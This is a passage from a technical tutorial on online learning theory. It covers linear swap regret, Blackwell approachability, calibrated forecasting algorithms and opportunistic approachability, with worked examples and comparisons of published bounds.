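The learner has to optimize over the set of self-maps, which is easy if P has few corners or few inequalities. For the square, we can test whether a map is a self-map by checking that it sends all four corners into the square. But Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues prove in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) that even this test can take exponentially many queries when only an oracle for P is available.

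The argument compares a ball with the same ball missing a small cap in an unknown direction. Reflection through the centre maps the full ball to itself but sends some points of the sliced ball into the missing cap. Only queries at points in that cap distinguish the two sets, and a ball in d dimensions has room for exponentially many separate caps. This hardness result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it implies that no fast general method can compute an agent's linear swap regret from a record of play.

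### An ellipsoid search in every round

Daskalakis and colleagues get around this by noticing that the reduction only uses the fact that φₜ has a fixed point in P. We can test for one by minimizing |φ(p) − p|² over P, a convex problem. If the minimum is zero, the minimizing p is a fixed point. Otherwise, let u be the vector φ(p) − p at the minimizing p, and let z be the point of P farthest in direction u. No self-map can move z farther in direction u, but φ does, and this gives a hyperplane that separates φ from all self-maps.

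The learner can't simply switch to the set of all maps with fixed points, because that set isn't convex. On the interval from −1 to 1, the map 2x − 1 fixes the point 1 and the constant map 0 fixes the point 0, but their average, x − 1/2, has no fixed point.

The algorithm instead works with an outer approximation, a region that contains every self-map and has a manageable number of flat sides. After each gradient step, it runs the ellipsoid method in a small ball around the new position to look for a map with a fixed point. Whenever it finds a map without one, it cuts away part of the region. If the search finds no map with a fixed point, it enlarges the ball. Once it finds one, the agent plays that map's fixed point.

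The regret is of order d⁴√T. The time per round is polynomial in d and T, but the proof allows for about 2,000·d⁸T² runs of the ellipsoid method in one round.

### The hull of best-response payoffs

Anagnostides and colleagues avoid the self-maps by treating the problem as approachability. The payoff vector r(p, ℓ) contains the d² products of a coordinate of ℓ and a coordinate of p, followed by ℓ. The response b(ℓ) is the point of P with the smallest loss against ℓ, so finding it takes one call to a linear-optimization oracle for P. The target set S is the convex hull of the points r(b(ℓ), ℓ).

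For any one self-map φ, the agent's average regret is a linear function of its average payoff. At every point of S this function is zero or negative, because φ(b(ℓ)) is a point of P and can't do better against ℓ than b(ℓ). The regret per round is therefore at most

2 · (largest norm of any self-map) · (distance from the average payoff to S),

where the norm of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

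In the square example, the average payoff has only one nonzero coordinate, the loss on y times x, which is −1. At the nearest point of S, this coordinate and the loss on y times y are both −1/2, so the distance is about 0.71.

The agent now runs Bernstein and Shimkin's algorithm. It solves the scalar game for itself and a fictitious opponent, and stores the payoff of the best response to that opponent. If the average target is the nearest point we found, the scalar payoff is ℓ_y(x − y)/2, where ℓ_y is the loss on y. The opponent can choose either sign for ℓ_y, so the agent's best choice is y = x. The best self-map would have given the same point, but the agent found it by solving a small game over P.

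Blackwell's algorithm would also play y = x in this state, but it would first have to find the nearest point in S. Its hyperplane touches S, whereas the response method's may cut through S. Finding where a supporting hyperplane touches S would take a search over all ℓ, and b(ℓ) jumps from corner to corner as ℓ varies.

The same algorithm controls profile swap regret, which is zero exactly when the average payoff lies in S. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) also describes profile swap regret as a response-based approachability problem. The agent can't compute its linear swap regret, but it knows the gap between its two averages, which is at least the distance to S. Multiplying this gap by twice a bound on the norms of the self-maps gives a guarantee on linear swap regret that the agent can check during play.

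### Choosing coordinates

The regret bound is

4√T · (longest payoff vector) · (largest norm of any self-map),

and both lengths depend on the units in which we measure P. For the square, they are √3 and √2, so the bound is about 10√T. If we measure x in units a hundred times smaller, the square becomes a rectangle that is 200 long and 2 wide. A self-map can now multiply y by 100 and put the result in place of x. Both lengths rise to about 100, and the bound becomes 40,000√T, although the problem is the same.

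The algorithm therefore changes coordinates once, before the first round. It finds the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid inside P, and applies the linear map that turns this ellipsoid into the unit ball. It applies the inverse transpose of that map to the losses, which preserves every inner product ⟨ℓ, p⟩ and hence the regret.

Suppose P is centrally symmetric (it contains −p whenever it contains p). By John's theorem, P then lies between the unit ball and a ball of radius √d. Every loss vector has length at most 1, since a longer one would give some point of the unit ball a loss above 1. The payoff vectors therefore have length at most √(d + 1).

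Knowing that P lies between these two balls isn't enough to bound the self-maps well. An ellipsoid with half its axes of length √d and the other half of length 1 also fits between them, and a map that exchanges long and short axes has norm of order d. The proof needs the points where P touches the unit ball. John's theorem says that one can give these contact points ξ positive weights that add up to d, so that the weighted sum of the matrices ξξᵀ is the identity and the weighted sum of the ξ is zero. At each contact point, P lies in the half-space ⟨ξ, p⟩ ≤ 1. Since φ maps the unit ball into P,

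|Mᵀξ| ≤ 1 − ⟨a, ξ⟩.

Squaring this and taking the weighted sum shows that the squared entries of M sum to at most d + |a|² ≤ 2d. With a included, the norm of φ is at most √(3d), and the regret is at most 8d√T when d ≥ 3.

If P isn't symmetric, we shift it so that it contains the origin and use the John ellipsoid of the convex hull of P and −P. If φ is a self-map of P, then φ/3 is a self-map of this hull, so the norms are at most three times as large and the regret is still of order d√T.

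### Rounds and work per round

To bring the average regret below ε in the symmetric case, we need 8d/√T ≤ ε, or 64d²/ε² rounds. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 640,000 rounds. The paper gives 16d³/ε² rounds and calls this an improvement by a factor of d⁵ over the d⁸/ε² rounds of the ellipsoid algorithm. These figures fit a weaker bound of order d^(3/2)√T, which the February 2026 version states for sets that aren't symmetric. With the bound of order d√T, the improvement is a factor of d⁸/d² = d⁶.

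| Algorithm | Regret | Rounds | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, Greenwald and Marks | d√T | d²/ε² | Optimizing over self-maps, intractable in general |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | d⁴√T | d⁸/ε² | Ellipsoid searches for a map with a fixed point |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | d√T | d²/ε² | One scalar game and one best response |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

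The factor d⁶ comes from comparing published bounds, and the algorithms themselves differ by less. Daskalakis and colleagues allow every coordinate of the loss to be as large as 1, which in their coordinates permits losses far above 1 per round. Their algorithm could also use coordinates based on the John ellipsoid, which shorten the payoff vectors and self-maps. With a suitable step size, its regret bound would then also fall to order d√T. The reduction in rounds therefore comes mainly from the coordinates, while the response method removes the search through self-maps in every round.

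Finding the John ellipsoid may itself be slow. Anagnostides and colleagues write that convex optimization finds it in polynomial time, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, say this step may not run in polynomial time. The running time depends on how P is given. If we have a list of inequalities, finding the largest ellipsoid inside P is a standard convex program, but an oracle for P doesn't give us such a program.

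An agent with only an oracle can use cruder coordinates. Polynomial-time algorithms can put P in isotropic position, where its points have mean zero and equal spread in every direction. P then lies between balls of radius 1 and d + 1, the payoff vectors have length of order d, and the self-maps have norm of order d^(3/2), so the regret is of order d^(5/2)√T. Farina and Perdomo prove a bound of the same order for a method based on forecasts, but their set is already in John's coordinates.

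### From self-maps to constraints

Constrained regret has the same structure as this problem, with a hull that may be hard to search and responses that are easy to compute.

The powers of d don't carry over to constrained regret, because they come from the norms of self-maps, which constrained regret doesn't involve. The distance bound there, ρ/√n, depends only on the payoff span. In the linear swap regret problem, the agent loses nothing by aiming for the hull, because every point of the hull has no linear swap regret, but in the safe-or-risky game it loses up to 1/4 of a unit of reward per round.

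The scalar game must also be tractable. Anagnostides and colleagues extend their regret bound to self-maps given by low-degree polynomials, with the agent choosing a probability distribution over P in each round. To respond to a fixed ℓ in the scalar game, the agent must then minimize a polynomial over P, which can be hard even though b(ℓ) is still easy to compute. Farina and Perdomo note that no efficient version of the method is known for this case.

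### No algorithm does better on every set

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, for some symmetric sets, every algorithm has expected linear swap regret of order d√T. Their proof uses a larger version of the square example, in which one part of the agent's choice predicts the losses on the other part. The agent picks two vectors, x and y, with d entries each. The absolute values of x's entries add up to at most 1, and each entry of y lies between −1 and 1.

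The opponent first divides the game into d periods and uses the losses on x to make the agent keep changing its choice. In period k, the agent earns 1 per unit of weight on entry k of x, 1/2 per unit on later entries, and nothing on earlier entries. An agent that leaves its weight on later entries in period k has high regret, because a self-map could have moved that weight to entry k without losing anything in earlier periods. If the regret on x exceeds d√T at the end of a period, the opponent has succeeded and sets all later losses on x to zero. Otherwise, the agent must have put substantial weight on at least d/15 entries, each for at least T/(16d) rounds.

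The losses on y are random. In each round the opponent picks two entries of y and gives one a loss of 1/2 per unit and the other a loss of −1/2 per unit. Any y the agent plays has an expected loss of zero. But in hindsight, a self-map can replace y with Mx for any matrix M with entries between −1 and 1.

Each entry of M links one entry of x to one entry of y. Both entries matter in about T/d² rounds, and their random losses over those rounds sum to about √T/d, either positive or negative. The best M has the right sign in every entry, so it gains about √T/d from each of roughly d² pairs, or d√T in total. A self-map can use more information from x when the agent varies x more.

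This result shows that the bound for the 2008 reduction is also the best possible up to logarithmic factors, although the reduction is computationally intractable. Some sets are easier, such as the probability distributions over d actions, for which we saw a bound of order √(dT log d).

The lower bound applies only when T is at least 16d²(d + 1)², about 194,000 for d = 10. The upper bound of 8d√T becomes nontrivial after 16d² rounds, or 1,600 for d = 10, since regret can never exceed 2 per round. For T between these two values, a better algorithm may exist. The proof of the lower bound also needs an opponent who is free to choose any losses. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) concerns rates below √T in games whose strategy sets have flat sides. The set in the lower bound has flat sides too, so such rates are possible only against opponents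 with less freedom.

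## Responding to calibrated forecasts

Bernstein and Shimkin's agent solves a scalar game in every round to find a fictitious opponent to respond to. In an older method, the agent forecasts in each round how likely the real opponent is to choose each of its actions, then plays the response to that forecast. This method needs neither a projection nor a scalar game. Its forecasts only need to be calibrated, not correct in every round, which would be impossible against an arbitrary opponent. Calibrated forecasts are hard to produce when the opponent has many actions.

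### Calibration error

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 40% of the days for which she announces a 40% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she announces. For an opponent with d actions, a forecast f is a vector of d probabilities. Let n_f be the number of rounds, out of T, in which the agent's forecast was f, and let q̄_f be the opponent's frequencies over those rounds. The calibration error is

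Σ_f (n_f/T) · |q̄_f − f|₁,

where |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x.

In the safe-or-risky game, a forecast needs only one number, the probability that the opponent plays 2. Suppose the agent forecast 1/2 in 60 rounds, and the opponent played 2 in 33 of them. In another 40 rounds the agent forecast 1, and the opponent played 2 in 38 of them. The observed frequencies of 2 are 0.55 and 0.95, each 0.05 away from its forecast. The frequency of 1 is off by the same amount, so the calibration error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

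A forecast of 0.71 in all hundred rounds would have had no calibration error, since the opponent played 2 in 71 of them. Calibration therefore rules out only errors that someone could correct by looking at the forecasts, and it doesn't measure how informative the forecasts are.

In the umbrella game, using the running frequency of rain as the forecast failed when N dry days were followed by N days of rain. Those forecasts were badly calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.35 between the forecast and the observed frequency of rain.

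A forecaster whose forecasts are predictable cannot be calibrated against every opponent. The opponent can play 2 whenever the forecast probability of 2 is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 1/2. The agent therefore spreads each round's weight over several forecasts. If round t gives weight w_t(f) to forecast f, then n_f is the sum of these weights over all rounds and q̄_f is the weighted frequency. The agent plays the average of the responses p*(f) with the same weights, so the opponent may know the weights before it moves.

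### Grouping the rounds by forecast

Suppose first that there is one forecast per round. In every round with forecast f, the agent plays the same mixed action, p*(f). The expected payoff is linear in the opponent's mixed action, so the average payoff is

r̄ = Σ_f (n_f/T) · r(p*(f), q̄_f).

Now replace the observed frequencies q̄_f with the forecast f. This gives the point

s = Σ_f (n_f/T) · r(p*(f), f),

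which is a weighted average of response payoffs and therefore lies in their convex hull S. To get from q̄_f to f, we have to move a total probability of |q̄_f − f|₁/2 from some of the opponent's actions to others. Moving all of the probability would change the expected payoff by at most the payoff span ρ. Hence

d(r̄, S) ≤ |r̄ − s| ≤ (ρ/2) · calibration error.

The same proof works with weights on several forecasts, because the expected payoff is also linear in the agent's mixed action. Fishelson and Mohri (2026) give this argument for general convex sets of actions in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*. The response map does not need to be continuous, because both payoffs in each group use the same p*(f).

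In the example with a hundred rounds, the response to a forecast of 1/2 is to always play risky, and the response to a forecast of 1 is to play risky half the time. The average payoff is (0.8, 0.52, 0.71) and s is (0.8, 0.5, 0.7). The two points are about 0.022 apart, well below the bound of 0.087, because the errors in the two groups have opposite signs and partly cancel.

### Calibration as an approachability problem

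In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published the first algorithm for calibrated forecasts against arbitrary opponents. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) explains that they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Over the rounds with forecast f, the average score is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from f to their mean, q̄_f. A forecaster is therefore nearly calibrated if replacing each forecast with another could not have lowered the average score much. This turns calibration into a problem of minimizing swap regret.

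In 2009, Vianney Perchet gave an explicit approachability algorithm that responds to calibrated forecasts. That year, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu also used such responses in the second of their two algorithms for constrained regret. The 2010 paper *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring* extends the link between regret and calibration to agents who see only signals of the opponent's actions.

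Conversely, Perchet shows that approachability algorithms can produce calibrated forecasts, though Lee and colleagues note that his reductions between the two problems can be inefficient. Suppose the forecasts are restricted to a finite grid, and the payoff vector has a block of d coordinates for each forecast on the grid. If the agent forecasts f and the opponent plays b, the block for f is the vector with a 1 for action b and zeros elsewhere, minus f, and all other blocks are zero. Over T rounds, the block for f averages (n_f/T)(q̄_f − f), so the absolute values of the average payoff vector's coordinates sum to the calibration error.

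Let η be the largest ℓ₁ distance from any mixed action q of the opponent to the nearest grid point. The target set contains all payoff vectors with ℓ₁ norm at most η. If the agent knew q, it could forecast the nearest grid point, and its expected payoff would lie in this set. The dual condition therefore holds, and by Blackwell's theorem the agent can bring its calibration error down to η.

### The cost of a grid

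With a step of 1/10, every probability in a forecast is a multiple of 1/10. This allows 11 different forecasts for two outcomes, 92,378 for ten, and about 20 million for twenty.

The number of forecasts also determines how many rounds the agent needs. Any two payoff vectors in the calibration game are at most 2 apart, so Blackwell's algorithm gets within 2/√T of the target set. Converting this Euclidean distance into a sum of absolute values over N blocks costs a factor of √(Nd), which gives

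calibration error ≤ η + 2√(Nd/T).

| Outcomes | Forecasts on the grid | Rounding error η | Rounds until the second term is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.5 | about 370 million |
| 20 | about 20 million | 1 | about 160 billion |

The rounding error grows with the number of outcomes because every coordinate can be off by 0.05. With twenty equally likely outcomes, each has probability 0.05, and every forecast on the grid is at least 1 away from the truth. To reduce the rounding error to 0.1 for ten outcomes, we need a grid step of 1/50 and about 12.6 billion forecasts.

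The opponent in the processor problem has ten actions. Responding to calibrated forecasts guarantees a distance from S of at most 0.6 after 370 million rounds, which take 68 days at one round every 16 milliseconds. The method with the fictitious opponent guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 after 400 rounds, which take 6.4 seconds. More generally, Marinov and colleagues write that standard calibration algorithms keep a weight for every grid point and that their error falls like T raised to a power of order −1/d.

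With two outcomes, computation is not an obstacle, since Abernethy and colleagues' forecaster finds each forecast by binary search. But even with two outcomes, calibration converges more slowly than approachability. The error per round of Foster and Vohra's method falls like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. According to Peng, the best possible total error over T rounds is at least of order T^0.543 for a forecaster who draws a single forecast each round, so the error per round cannot fall faster than T^(−0.457), which is slightly slower than approachability's 1/√T.

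### What Hazan and Kakade proved

Bernstein and Shimkin call calibration "computationally hard", citing Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012), but that paper's theorem is narrower than their summary.

The theorem concerns weak calibration, a smoother requirement that deterministic forecasters can meet. Weak calibration divides the space of forecasts into small simplices and spreads each round's weight over the corners of the simplex that contains the forecast, rather than assigning the round to one grid point, so a small change in the forecast changes the weights only slightly. The precision ε is the size of the simplices.

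Hazan and Kakade prove that if, for some constant c > 0, an algorithm achieves a weak calibration error of ε^c at every precision ε in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, then PPAD is contained in RP. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that PPAD is not contained in RP.

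The proof uses the forecaster to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixed actions from which neither player can gain much by deviating.

1. The forecaster predicts the joint action of the two players.
2. Each player takes a smoothed best response to the forecast of the other's action. It averages its best responses to many forecasts close to the announced one, so that its behaviour doesn't jump.
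3. We draw an outcome from these two responses and show it to the forecaster.
4. After many rounds, we pick one at random, pick a nearby corner of the triangulation, and return the smoothed best responses to it.

In every round, the expected outcome is the players' response to the forecast. Calibrated forecasts must therefore usually be close to the responses they produce, and a forecast that is close to its response gives an approximate equilibrium.

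This argument works only at very high precision. When each player has d actions, the equilibrium error includes a term 22dε^(1/3). In a game with ten actions each, that term falls below 0.1 only when ε is below about one ten-billionth. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient forecasts at moderate accuracy. It also concerns total computing time and doesn't determine how many rounds calibration takes. Peng adds that the proof depends on the forecaster being deterministic, whereas ordinary calibration requires a randomized one.

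### Forecasting without a grid

Peng's algorithm was the first to need a number of rounds polynomial in the number of outcomes, d, at any fixed accuracy. It reaches an error of ε in about d^(1/ε²) rounds, up to factors of log(1/ε) in the exponent. Its forecasts are past frequencies of the outcomes over different windows of time.

The algorithm mixes several simple forecasters. The first forecasts the frequencies since the start of the game and updates its forecast H times in total. The second divides the game into H intervals, starts over in each one, and updates its forecast H times per interval. The next divides each of those intervals into H parts, and so on for L levels. In each round, the algorithm picks one forecaster uniformly at random.

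A single window isn't enough, because the opponent can change its frequencies after the forecaster has learned them. Peng bounds the effect of these changes using entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If the frequencies differ between parts of an interval, their average entropy is lower than the entropy of the frequencies over the whole interval. Entropy lies between 0 and log d, so it cannot drop much at every level. The average drop over L levels is at most about (log d)/L, and the calibration error is at most about √((log d)/L).

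*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to any convex set of forecasts and any norm. Its algorithm, TreeCal, is almost the same as Peng's, but the paper analyses it as a swap regret algorithm. If a learner choosing points from the forecast set can keep its ordinary regret to order √(κT), TreeCal needs about exp(κ/ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For probability distributions over d outcomes, κ is log d, which recovers Peng's result. For forecasts in a Euclidean ball, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the dimension.

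These results show that calibration need not take exponentially many rounds in high dimensions, but they don't yet make it practical. Peng sets H to 1/ε⁴ and L to (log d)/ε², and the game lasts H^L rounds. For ε = 0.1 this is d^921, or 10^921 rounds for ten outcomes. A sufficiently fine grid needs fewer than d^921 rounds until d reaches about 2,100, where both bounds exceed 10^3,000. Each round takes little computation, of order d log(1/ε).

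### No algorithm is polynomial in both

Peng also proves that every algorithm needs at least d^(log(1/ε)) rounds in the worst case, up to constants in the exponent. If ε shrinks like 1/d, this bound grows faster than any polynomial in d.

Fishelson and colleagues prove a stronger bound in terms of accuracy. For some constant c > 0, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε within

exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

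rounds. If we let ε shrink like d^(−3/7), both terms in the minimum equal d^(1/14), and the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. Unlike Hazan and Kakade's theorem, this bound holds for forecasters with unlimited computing power.

Their proof uses the method of this section to derive a lower bound for calibration. An agent who responds optimally to calibrated forecasts of its losses has low full swap regret, which compares its loss with what it would have lost by applying any fixed function from actions to actions to its choices. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues showed in 2024 that full swap regret takes exponentially many rounds to control in some games, so calibration must take that long too.

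The bound matters only for enormous d, since d^(1/14) is only about 2.7 even with a million outcomes. It also doesn't limit approachability itself, because the method with the fictitious opponent keeps its error of ρ/√n in any number of dimensions. Calibration is therefore a stronger condition than an agent with a single target set needs.

### Harmonic weights

Fishelson and Mohri reduce the number of rounds to d^(O(1/ε)), where O(1/ε) is at most a constant times 1/ε. They obtain the same bound for forecasting d yes-or-no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities, for which every earlier bound was exponential in d. Their algorithm replaces Peng's tree of intervals with harmonic weights, 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, which decrease with age. They thought of averaging both before and after computing responses, and used the AI model Gemini 3 Deep Think to help simplify this to harmonic weights.

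For approachability, the agent starts with the response to an arbitrary forecast. After each round it does the following.

1. Average all of the opponent's actions so far, giving the latest a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, the one before that 1/5 and so on, and divide by the sum of the weights. Store the result as a forecast.
2. Compute the response to this forecast and store it.
3. In the next round, play the average of all stored responses, again with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the latest to the oldest.

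Suppose the opponent in the safe-or-risky game plays 2, 2, 1.

| Round | Opponent plays | Stored forecast of 2 | Stored response (probability of risky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8/23 | 1 |

The third forecast is (1/3 + 1/5)/(1 + 1/3 + 1/5) = 8/23. In round 4, the agent plays risky with probability

(1 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/5 · 1/2)/(1 + 1/3 + 1/5) = 19/23,

or about 0.83. Each round takes one response computation, and unlike the method with the fictitious opponent, this one doesn't need the payoff table once the agent has a response map.

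The agent must store every response. Over a day of the processor problem, forecasts and responses would total about 113 million numbers, whereas the fictitious-opponent method stores two average vectors. Computing the weighted averages from scratch would also take longer each round, but a fast Fourier transform keeps the average time per round to order log² T.

The response stored after round s contributes to the average payoff in later rounds, against the opponent's actions in those rounds. The corresponding target point pairs the same response with the stored forecast, which is an average of the opponent's actions up to round s. The error therefore depends on how the opponent's later actions differ from its earlier ones, with actions further from round s weighted less in both cases.

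Before we divide by the sums of the weights, the comparison uses a matrix with entries 1/(2(t − s) − 1), known as a discrete Hilbert transform. The absolute values in a row sum to order log T, but positive and negative entries cancel, so the matrix never lengthens a vector by more than a factor of π/2. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is about (log T)/2, leaves an error of order 1/log T.

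Fishelson and Mohri also prove that, for any forecast set or norm, no other choice of weights in this two-step scheme improves their bound by more than a constant factor. A much better rate would require a different scheme or analysis.

### A logarithmic rate

An error of order 1/log T falls very slowly. Halving it requires squaring the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million, whereas halving an error of order 1/√T requires only four times as many rounds.

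Suppose the two-phase opponent plays 2 for the first half of the game and 1 for the second, and the harmonic method starts from a forecast of 1. In the second half, the agent should always play risky, but it still gives some weight to the cautious responses from the first half.

| Rounds | Harmonic method: distance to S against this opponent | Fictitious opponent: guaranteed distance against every opponent |
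|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 2 million | about 0.019 | 0.0012 |

The proven guarantees for harmonic weights are much weaker than these figures. For calibrated forecasts in a Euclidean ball, the constants in the proof guarantee an error of 0.1 only after about 10^123 rounds.

The slow rate can still be worthwhile when the dimension is very large and a rough guarantee is enough. By analysing approachability directly, Fishelson and Mohri sometimes get a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension. For example, when both players choose points from cubes and the distance to S is measured in a norm adapted to the possible payoffs, the agent needs exp(O(1/ε)) rounds in any dimension. For other sets the dimension still matters, and for some norms their general bound on calibration is exponential in a power of d.

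Several agents can also share the same calibrated forecasts. Suppose two agents face the same opponent in the safe-or-risky game, one with a cost limit of 1/2 and the other with a limit of 1/4. Each can compute its own response to the shared forecasts. If they used a fictitious opponent instead, each would have to solve its own scalar games, because the fictitious opponent depends on an agent's payoffs and past play.

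Some users need a single forecast instead of a weighted list, and drawing one at random can ruin calibration. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin each round for T rounds, and the forecaster spreads its weight evenly over T slightly different forecasts near 1/2. The calibration error is small because each forecast has a weighted frequency close to 1/2. But if the forecaster draws one forecast per round, more than a third of the forecasts come up exactly once. The observed frequency for each of these is 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by almost 1/2. Fishelson and Mohri solve this by keeping the same weights for a block of rounds and drawing a new forecast each round. An agent that plays the average response also avoids the problem.

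### Forecasts that pass fewer tests

An agent with only one response map can do without full calibration. Farina and Perdomo show this for regret problems in which the agent picks a point z from a convex set, the opponent picks a loss vector ℓ, and the agent forecasts ℓ and plays the best point against its forecast f. For any rule φ that would replace z with φ(z), the regret in one round is

⟨ℓ, z − φ(z)⟩ = ⟨f, z − φ(z)⟩ + ⟨ℓ − f, z − φ(z)⟩.

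The first term on the right is never positive, because z is the best point against f. The agent therefore has low regret if the forecast errors ℓ − f have little correlation with z − φ(z). Checking this requires one test for each rule φ in the comparison, instead of one for every possible forecast. With n suitably scaled tests, Farina and Perdomo keep the total error to order √(T log n), so the error per round falls as 1/√T.

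To produce such forecasts, a no-regret learner puts more weight on the tests that past forecasts have failed. The weighted tests combine into a single function h, and the forecaster looks for a distribution over forecasts f for which the expected value of ⟨h(f), y − f⟩ is at most slightly above zero for every possible outcome y. Farina and Perdomo call this problem an expected variational inequality. Algorithms can solve it in polynomial time even when h is discontinuous, given an oracle for the set of outcomes.

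The same idea works for approachability. In the safe-or-risky game, let y be 1 if the opponent plays 2 and 0 otherwise. If the agent forecasts f and plays p*(f), its expected payoff differs from the target point r(p*(f), f) by

(0, p*(f)(y − f), y − f).

The average payoff is close to S if the totals A = Σ p*(f)(y − f) and B = Σ (y − f) both grow more slowly than T, so it is enough to test the forecasts on these two totals.

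The agent can keep A and B small with a single forecast per round. It forecasts an f for which A · p*(f) + B = 0, if one exists. Otherwise, it forecasts 1 if the expression is positive for every f and 0 if it is negative for every f. In each case, (A · p*(f) + B)(y − f) is at most zero whatever the opponent does, so A² + B² grows by at most 2 per round. The distance from the average payoff to S is therefore at most √(2/T), which falls to 0.05 after 800 rounds.

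For example, suppose the agent starts with a forecast of 1/2 and the opponent plays 2, 2, 1. The second and third forecasts are both 1. After the third round, A is 0 and B is −1/2, so the next forecast is 0 and the agent plays risky.

These forecasts are predictable, so they cannot be fully calibrated against every opponent. They are also tailored to one agent, because the test for A contains p*(f). An agent with a cost limit of 1/4 would need a different test and possibly different forecasts. Fishelson and Mohri point out that forecasts must be fully calibrated to work for every bounded response map.

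## Approaching a smaller set when the opponent restricts its play

An agent with a single response map can get by with forecasts that pass only a few tests. Full calibration has another advantage, though, which matters when the opponent doesn't use its full freedom. Suppose all of the opponent's mixed actions lie in a convex set Q that the agent doesn't know. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2014), in *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems*, call a strategy opportunistic if, for every such Q, the average payoff converges to

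S(Q) = the convex hull of the points r(p*(q), q) with q in Q.

If Q contains every mixed action, this is the usual hull of response payoffs, so an opportunistic agent keeps its guarantee against arbitrary opponents.

In the safe-or-risky game, if q never exceeds 1/2, the response is always to play risky. S(Q) then contains only points of the form (1, q, q), so the average reward must approach 1, instead of the 1 − q̄/2 that the agent can secure against every opponent. If q varies on both sides of 1/2, the guarantee lies between these two values. The table shows the guarantee for opponents whose q averages 1/2.

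| Range of q | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 |

An opportunistic agent can even reach targets that are not approachable. In the umbrella game, no strategy guarantees against every opponent that the agent stays dry on at least 80% of days and carries the umbrella needlessly on at most 20%. But if the probability of rain never exceeds 1/4, the response p = q meets both limits. Marinov and colleagues suggest choosing responses whose payoffs are as close as possible to the target, so that the agent reaches it whenever Q makes this possible.

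### Why a target fixed in advance is not enough

As we saw, approaching S guarantees an average reward of only 3/4 against a fair coin, although always playing risky would earn 1. Principato and Stoltz prove that an agent who knows Q can instead approach S(Q) by projecting onto it and solving the scalar game against only the mixed actions in Q. Without knowing Q, the agent can't tell which half-spaces it can force. For example, if q is at most 1/2, always playing risky keeps expected reward minus expected cost at 1/2 or more. But against an opponent who always plays 2, reward and cost are equal whatever the agent does, so no mixed action forces this half-space against every opponent.

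Bernstein and Shimkin's method has a related problem, because the fictitious opponent's q* can lie outside Q. Suppose that the real opponent's mixed action is always q = 1/2, that the average payoff is (0.94, 0.47, 0.50), and that the average target is (0.96, 0.44, 0.48). The gap is then (0.02, −0.03, −0.02). Action 2 gives the lower scalar payoff against both safe and risky, so q* = 1. The agent therefore adds the point (1/2, 1/2, 1) to its average target, as if it faced an opponent who always plays action 2.

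In this particular game, the method's reward still approaches 1. The quantity 2(q − c) − (1 − u) is positive at the response payoff for any q above 1/2 and zero at all other response payoffs. It is never positive for an expected payoff against an opponent with q at most 1/2. As the average payoff and the average target converge, the weight on responses to q* above 1/2 must therefore go to zero.

Other games don't have this property. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, both players choose 0 or 1. The payoff is 2 if both choose 0, −2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise, and the agent wants an average payoff of at least 1 in absolute value. It responds by choosing 0 if the opponent chooses 0 with probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Against an opponent who chooses 0 with probability 2/3 in every round, the agent averages 4/3.

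Bernstein and Shimkin's method does much worse. When the average target is above the average payoff, the agent chooses 0 and the fictitious opponent chooses 1, which adds a target of −2. When the average target is below the average payoff, the agent chooses 1 and the fictitious opponent chooses 0, which adds a target of 2. The agent chooses 0 in only 4/9 of the rounds, and its average payoff settles at 2/9.

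### Why calibrated forecasts stay near Q

The observed frequencies of the opponent's actions are close to f over the rounds in which a calibrated forecaster announced f. By the law of large numbers, they are also close to the average of the opponent's mixed actions in those rounds, which lies in Q because Q is convex. So apart from a vanishing fraction of rounds, the forecasts lie close to Q and the target points r(p*(f), f) lie close to S(Q). The agent never has to identify Q. In the example with 0 and 1, the forecasts approach 2/3 and the agent earns 4/3.

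If the response map jumps at the edge of Q, a forecast just outside Q can lead to a very different payoff. Bernstein and colleagues therefore enlarge S(Q) to include the limits of such payoffs. This enlargement is unnecessary in the worked game because its p* is continuous.

For constrained regret, the agent attains the original benchmark u* against an opponent who plays a fixed mixed action, and at least the lower convex hull of u* against any other opponent. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin had already announced this result in *Opportunistic Strategies for Generalized No-Regret Problems* (2013).

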